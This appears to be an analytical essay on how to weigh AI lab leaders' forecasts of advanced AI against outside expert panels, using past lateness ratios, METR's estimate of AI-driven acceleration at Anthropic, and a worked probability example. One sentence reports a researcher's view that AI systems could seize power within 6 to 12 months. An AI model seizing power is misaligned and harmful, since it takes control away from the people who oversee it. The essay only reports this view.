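Anthropic took over a year to go from almost no AI-written code to 90%, even though it had the best access to the technology, no regulator in the way and a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted it to happen. Hutton and colleagues found that managers usually forecast best when the result depends on their own company's actions, but the change among Amodei's own staff took two and a half to three times as long as he predicted. Less eager organisations will probably take longer, though later adopters will start with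 better models.

### Whether to weight individuals separately

Altman says "may" in his forecasts, Amodei gives a number of months, and Musk says "for sure", but their records are too short to support a separate multiplier for each. In the earlier vendor example, the standard deviation on the log scale was 0.3 between forecasters and 0.5 for single outcomes. On those assumptions, a forecaster's one resolved forecast should get about a quarter of the weight, and the general figure for similar forecasters should get the rest.

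If the general multiplier is 2, as it was for the vendors, Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's code would raise his multiplier to about 2.2, and OpenAI's forecast of a research intern would lower its multiplier to about 1.7. A two-year forecast would then become 4.4 years if it came from Amodei and 3.3 years if it came from OpenAI. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 80% range for either would span more than five years.

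Amodei's summary of his record is vaguer than his forecasts. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". If a two-year forecast comes true one or two years late, its lateness ratio is 1.5 or 2. Musk's expressions of certainty now deserve even less weight, because he has already used them for a date that is about to pass.

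## How much weight lab leaders' forecasts of advanced AI deserve

Lab leaders' most important forecasts are about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at most cognitive work. The dates in most of these forecasts haven't arrived yet, and some leaders expect such AI within three years. Insiders' dates for medical AI were mostly too early, which is a reason to add years to the leaders' dates. But most outsiders have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve, so ignoring the leaders would probably be a mistake too.

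### The current forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to the Chinese news report *从"三到五年"到"两到三年",哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), in April he called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029 in four months. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that other outlets report longer ranges from early 2026, so the exact path is disputed.

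Hassabis has also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The result would be fairly easy to judge, but a system could pass and still be poor at ordinary office work.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar for AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described it as a machine that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can, which he now calls "minimal AGI". For "full AGI", a system must cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal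 AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI falls well short of top experts, so Legg's date for advanced AI is the early 2030s.

Legg's forecast is also unusually old. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036. He co-founded DeepMind the following year, so he made the forecast before he had an AI company to promote. One of his premises, that computers performing 10^18 calculations a second would be common by 2020, was too optimistic. The first machine to reach that speed on the standard supercomputer test did so in 2022.

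The shortest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no AI models. It published the *AI 2027* scenario, and its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

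In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a stricter question, about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
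| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do most people's typical cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
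| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job, within the cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The panel's medians apply only if the event happens this century. After accounting for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance only in the late 2050s.

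Different definitions explain part of the gap of twenty years or more between the leaders' forecasts and the panel's. A system would not meet the panel's definition if there were even one occupation it couldn't do, or if it charged $600 for work that a person does for $100. The panellists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it. But Legg puts only three to six years between his two levels of AGI, so a stricter definition probably can't account for the whole gap.

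### Reasons to expect the medical pattern

Lab leaders have much the same incentive as medical AI vendors. They need investors' money to buy computers, and that money is easier to raise if investors think advanced AI is close. Companies that went public through SPACs had a similar incentive and projected far more revenue than they earned.

Commercial interest can't be the main reason for the early forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates of all and wants companies to pause, and Legg made his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind. A leader's commercial stake may still affect how confidently they state a date in public.

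Medical forecasters also tended to confuse what a system could do with what people would do with it, and lab leaders' wording encourages the same mistake. Amodei's remark about AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks is a forecast about capability, but a student choosing a career could easily hear it as a forecast about jobs. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers forecast a gap of nearly 70 years between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour. If they are right, a leader's forecast could be accurate about capability but decades too early if read as a forecast about jobs.

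The 70-year figure is uncertain because the researchers' date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between one survey and the next, from 2164 to 2116. Coding tools and doctors' note-writing software also spread within a year or two of working well. Readers can treat a leader's date as a forecast of capability and estimate separately when people will use the technology.

### Reasons to expect something different

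A capability forecast comes true as soon as the system exists, even if no hospital buys it and no insurer pays for it. Most of the delay in England's chest AI programme came from contracts, approvals and computer connections, which didn't affect whether the software could read an X-ray. Someone who applies the programme's lateness ratio to a forecast of AGI is therefore including delays that don't affect when AGI will exist.

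But broad capability forecasts have been too early even without those obstacles. Hinton's radiology forecast came true within a year for single findings, but after five years AI still could not handle a radiologist's whole reading list. AGI is closer to doing the whole job, in every profession at once. If a definition of AGI includes "all" or "every", AI cannot meet it until it has the ability that takes longest to develop. If AI had an independent 95% chance of mastering each of twenty kinds of work by some date, its chance of mastering all twenty would be only 36%. In practice the abilities would improve together, so the chance would be higher, but still lower than for any one of them.

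AI labs face fewer obstacles than hospitals to using AI in their own work, because the company owns the model, its staff want to use it, and no regulator has to approve it first. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

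From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If AI is already speeding up the work that improves AI, advanced AI could come sooner than forecasts based on the old rate of progress suggest.

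AI faces fewer obstacles in a lab than in a hospital, but it still faces some. Even at Anthropic, AI took two and a half to three times as long as Amodei forecast to start writing 90% of the code. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers, the kind of task AI does best. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI would account for an acceleration of only 8%. METR also says its 80% figure is very uncertain.

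The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on METR's estimate. The project's methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, and they could not work out why their August model had been wrong.

Leaders also see models before anyone else does. That information is valuable, as the AI Futures Project's surprise at METR's findings shows, but outsiders often can't check what leaders say about it. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) could not explain Anthropic's speed-up, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for that. An unreleased model also mostly shows what the public will see some months later, so access to it should improve a forecast for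 2027 more than one for 2030. Even people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The best argument for giving weight to leaders' forecasts is that outsiders have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. More than four fifths of the progress the experts expected in eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

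Long-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Forecasts from the 2026 panel's superforecasters imply about 40% by 2047. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, and part of the 2022 definition concerned robots, so the real change may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

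Outsiders were too slow in forecasting test scores, but most of them were right about economic output and jobs, as Todd found. The panel's AGI question sets a cost limit and covers every occupation, so it may be closer to those subjects than to a benchmark. Many of the people who have shortened their forecasts since November were also reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report itself. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could seize power within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics.

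### Stakes that pull in different directions

Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon probably helps a lab leader raise money. Hassabis's second company, Isomorphic Labs, has a similar interest. It develops drugs with AI and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 from investors betting that AI will speed up science. It planned to begin its first human trial by the end of 2026, so readers can soon check whether it met that date.

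Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon may also help labs recruit, since researchers may want to be at a leading lab when it does. But leaders also have reasons to name later dates. A government that thinks advanced AI is two years away is more likely to regulate it, and leaders may worry about alarming the public, their customers or their own staff.

Hassabis's statements show how these motives can conflict. He told the Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", but he gave his shortest date yet in the same interview. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis had warned a week earlier of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. Someone whose only aim was to avoid new rules would not give such a short date or issue that warning. His statements are some evidence that he believes his date, though they could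 also impress investors.

The AI Futures Project also has a stake. It calls a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent, and a later date for advanced AI would weaken its case. Motives are a poor guide to whose dates are wrong when every side has a stake, so the example below doesn't separately correct for them.

### Shared views and a short record

People who think AGI is near are more likely to found or join a company that builds it. Shane Legg is the clearest case, since he held this belief before he co-founded DeepMind. Lab leaders therefore agree partly because of this selection, so several of them naming similar dates is much weaker evidence than it seems.

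A standard formula shows by how much. If $n$ forecasts are equally uncertain and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. Five leaders with a correlation of 0.8 (assumed) are worth 1.2 independent forecasters. If the correlation is 0.5 (assumed), which may be fairer given how often colleagues disagree, they are worth 1.7.

Few of the leaders' forecasts have come due, so there is little record to correct them with. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what its editors consider the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11, and only one was a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Choosing loud predictions probably makes the record look worse than it would for ordinary ones. The site also marks Altman's forecast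 that AI agents would join the workforce as missed, although on a reasonable reading it came true in programming.

Only one of the five settled forecasts, Musk's, was about human-level AI. He predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and he was wrong. The forecasts of advanced AI listed earlier are all still open. Amodei's, from January 2025, will be one of the first to come due, because his range ends in January 2028.

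The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions show how unstable such forecasts are. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported almost no change and somewhat more confidence. The group made its large revision in November, so anyone relying on the August forecast would have had to replan within three months. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

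### A worked example

Suppose a lab leader says in December 2026 that advanced AI is two years away. This could be a claim about capability, that such a system will exist by the end of 2028, or about deployment, that most companies will be using it for most of their cognitive work by then. In this example, the date under each reading is corrected using past errors and then combined with the panel's forecast.

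For capability forecasts, Todd's finding about company heads gives a lateness ratio between 1 and 3. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (a ratio of 1.5), later revised to about 75% (1.3). For deployment forecasts, the ratio was between 2.5 and 3 for Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's own code, and at least 4 for full use of the English chest AI programme.

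| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness ratio for capability | 1.5 (assumed) | Within Todd's range, and one of the two *AI 2027* figures |
| Lateness ratio for deployment | 3 (assumed) | Anthropic's code |
| Spread of outcomes around the corrected date | Standard deviation of 0.58 on the log scale (assumed) | Same as in the earlier vendor example |
| Outside forecast | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | The panel's experts; the shape of the curve between these points is assumed |
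| Weight on the leader | 75% or 25% (assumed) | Chosen to show the effect |

The combined chance is $wL + (1-w)E$, where $w$ is the weight on the leader, $L$ is the chance from the leader's corrected forecast, and $E$ is the chance from the expert panel. The corrected forecast's middle estimate is three years for capability and six for deployment.

| Reading of "two years" | Measure | Leader alone, corrected | 75% weight on leader | 25% weight on leader | Panel alone |
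|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chance by the end of 2030 | 69% | 52% | 19% | 2% |
| Capability | Date of even odds | End of 2029 | 2030 | 2046 | Late 2050s |
| Deployment | Chance by the end of 2030 | 24% | 19% | 8% | 2% |
| Deployment | Date of even odds | End of 2032 | 2034 | 2047 | Late 2050s |

Cutting the leader's weight from 75% to 25% lowers the chance by 2030 from 52% to 19%. Keeping the weight at 75% but treating the sentence as a deployment claim lowers it by the same amount. Finding out what the leader meant therefore matters as much as deciding how far to trust them, and it is usually easier, because a journalist can ask.

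The weight given to the leader's forecast affects the date when the odds reach 50% more than any other factor in the table. For the capability claim, changing the weight moves that date by sixteen years. At a 25% weight, what the leader meant hardly affects the date, because the panel's slow forecast largely determines it.

The size of the correction also affects the result, but usually by less than the weight does. If the leader's date needed no correction, the chance that the system exists by 2030 would be 67% with the higher weight and 24% with the lower one. If the lateness ratio were 2 instead of 1.5, the chances would be 38% and 14%.

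The example so far corrects the leader's forecast but not the panel's, although experts have lately expected slower progress than occurred. Suppose the panel's waiting times should be half as long. With a 25% weight on the leader, the chance by 2030 rises only from 19% to 24%, but the year it reaches 50% moves from 2046 to about 2037.

Changing the outside forecaster has an even larger effect. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. If it would give 80% by the end of 2030 (an assumed figure), the combined chance of that capability is 72% with a 75% weight on the lab leader and 77% with a 25% weight, so a reader who trusts the leader less expects advanced AI sooner. Giving lab leaders less weight leads to a later date only if the reader gives the remaining weight to a forecaster who expects advanced AI later than the leaders do.

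The panel answered a stricter question than the AI Futures Project did. On the deployment reading, an outside forecast of deployment itself would probably be later than the panel's date, so the 19% and 8% in the table are more likely too high than too low.

Choosing between the two weights is a judgement, and the choice can differ for the two readings. Company heads have recently forecast capability more accurately than superforecasters or most experts, which favours a weight near the higher one. Their record on deployment favours the lower weight, because although they underestimated their own sales, their forecasts about code came true late and their expectations about jobs and output were too high. With those weights, the leader's sentence implies roughly even odds that advanced AI will exist by the end of 2030 and about a one in twelve chance that most companies will be using it for most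 of their cognitive work.

Those figures rely on a panel that answered about six months before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The panel's next answers to the same question could change the result more than further argument about lab leaders' motives would.
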